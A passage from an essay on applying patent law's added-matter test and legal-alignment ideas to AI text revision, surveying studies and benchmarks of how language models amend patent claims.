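Borrowing a legal test for AI is part of a wider line of research. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, use the term *legal alignment* for designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. They describe three ways of doing this:

- AI systems can follow the content of the law, for example by not making fraudulent claims in an advertisement.
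- AI systems can use methods of legal interpretation to decide what a rule or instruction means in a situation its authors didn't foresee.
- Developers can use legal relationships, such as the one between an agent and a principal, as a model for how AI systems should treat people.

Applying the disclosure test to an essay belongs with the methods of interpretation, since patent law doesn't cover essays. The rules about when an agent should ask for clarification belong with the legal relationships.

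Kolt and colleagues give several reasons for turning to law, and some apply better than others to AI edits. One is legitimacy, because in a democracy people make laws through public and accountable institutions. That gives little support to using a patent rule for essays, since no legislature approved it for that purpose. Another reason, that law is concrete and has been tested in real disputes, applies well. Few style guides have been tested with as much at stake as in the bacteria case, where a university's patent application depended on what the judges decided "the bacteria" meant in one sentence.

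But Kolt and colleagues also value law because it has different rules for people in different roles. This is a reason to adapt a rule for patent applicants before applying it to an author and an editor, and it supports taking patent law's method of reading without its penalties.

Boeglin argues that people usually think of law as an umpire that penalises bad behaviour by AI, but that it could also be a coach that provides solutions to copy. Boeglin sees working out what people want from what they say and do as one of the main problems in alignment. In Boeglin's example, a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500. The best available room costs $1,000, while an equally good hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis is much cheaper. The right choice depends on whether the user is going to the race.

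Agency and contract law offer a lot of guidance on this kind of problem. Patent law offers less, because it mostly disregards what the inventor had in mind, but it has a detailed method for deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. For an AI editor, the disclosure test can therefore show whether a claim has changed, and agency law can help decide whether the model had permission to change it.

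*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI models with judges. A judge looks for patterns in earlier cases, while a model finds patterns in its training data and uses them to produce a likely response. Given "Once upon a", it will probably produce "time". The mechanism in revision D is a more sophisticated completion of the same kind, because in the texts a model has read, fat-reducing drugs taken with food often do work this way. Caputo describes part of the purpose of alignment as getting something other than the most likely output when people want something else.

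The comparison with judges is less helpful when several answers fit. A judge has to decide the case and, as Caputo describes it, chooses between the remaining options by considering justice, policy or principle. An editor usually doesn't have to decide. If "may" could be read two ways, it would be a mistake to choose the meaning that makes the better sentence when the editor can ask the researcher.

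### What happens when AI revises patent claims

Patent practice should be the best place to test whether AI models can revise a text without adding to it. Researchers have evaluated models on patent claims several times, but have mostly measured other things.

*Patent-CR* (Jiang, Scherz and Goetz, 2024) contains 22,606 pairs of claim sets from European patents, each consisting of the claims as first published and the claims as granted. One pair, for a compressor in a jet engine, shows how an applicant can add to a claim using only what the application already disclosed. The granted main claim adds a fan and the position of an air outlet, both taken from narrower claims in the original. The original also disclosed the two together, because the claim about the outlet referred back to "any preceding claim", including the one about the fan.

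The granted claims were also longer and harder to read on average than the originals. People usually want the opposite from an AI edit, and CoEdIT, the model built for ordinary text editing, did poorly because it made the claims shorter and more readable. Patent professionals gave its versions an average of 4.97 out of 10, compared with 5.58 for the unedited claims. GPT-4 scored highest, at 6.40, though Jiang and colleagues judged that its claims still weren't good enough to pass examination.

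These scores come from only six examples per model, and the models are now very old. The more lasting result is that counting shared words gave the better text the worse score, as it did with revision B. On BLEU, a common measure of shared wording, the unedited claims scored 0.63 against the granted version and GPT-4's revisions scored 0.45, even though the experts preferred GPT-4's revisions.

The experts rated completeness, clarity, consistent terminology and how well the claims connected the invention's features, but they didn't rate added matter. The pairs contain only claims, so a model working from them can't look in the description for features it could safely add.

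Leo, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection*, studied 7,385 American cases and found that applicants mostly make small changes. When they modified a claim, the typical new version was about 93% similar to the old one. The researchers then asked four models to amend claims in 100 of these cases and compared the size of each edit with the applicant's own:

| Model | Size of the typical edit (applicant's edit = 1) |
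| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.46 |

This is a sensible way to define a normal amount of editing, because it uses how a professional amended the same claim in response to the same objection. But a model could match the size of the applicant's edit while adding a feature that appears nowhere in the application. The models were given the claim, the examiner's objection and the earlier documents the examiner cited, but not the application's description, and the study didn't measure whether the description supports the amendment.

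Two recent benchmarks mention the rule. One of them, *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), had models write both examiners' objections and applicants' replies for 480 American patents, and included a "No-New-Matter Rule" in the instructions. Another model then scored the texts for qualities such as soundness and clarity, but did not separately score whether they followed the rule.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatentAgentBench*, also told models to make only amendments that the application supports. The researchers, who work for the patent software company PatSnap, tested seven models in various agent programs on 40 replies to patent examiners. Of the 27 combinations of model and program, 21 produced no passing replies. The best, GPT-5.6-Sol in a program called Hermes, passed nine of the 40.

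These poor results don't show that the models often add matter. The pass mark covers the whole reply, including its legal arguments and its understanding of the case, and some runs failed because the model couldn't process scanned documents. The researchers scored amendments separately for the models running in Claude Code, and five of them averaged below 20 out of 100. But that score combines several aspects of a good amendment, so an unsupported feature is only one possible reason for a low score. Newer models may do better.

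So even for patents, no published figure seems to exist for how often AI models add matter when they revise. No published study seems to apply the added-matter tests to AI edits of ordinary prose, either. The comparison here is therefore new and is supported only by arguments and examples.

Researchers could test it fairly easily. They could take real sentences, produce revisions like A, B, C and D for each, and ask two groups of people or AI models to judge them. One group would say whether each revision preserves the meaning. The other would say whether a knowledgeable reader could derive the revision directly and unambiguously from the original, and whether it omits anything the remaining claim depends on. Kaliutau's checklist for AI judges was a step in this direction, but that experiment had no faithful rewordings like B. Including them would show whether judges given the stricter question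 find more of the bad edits or just reject more edits of every kind.
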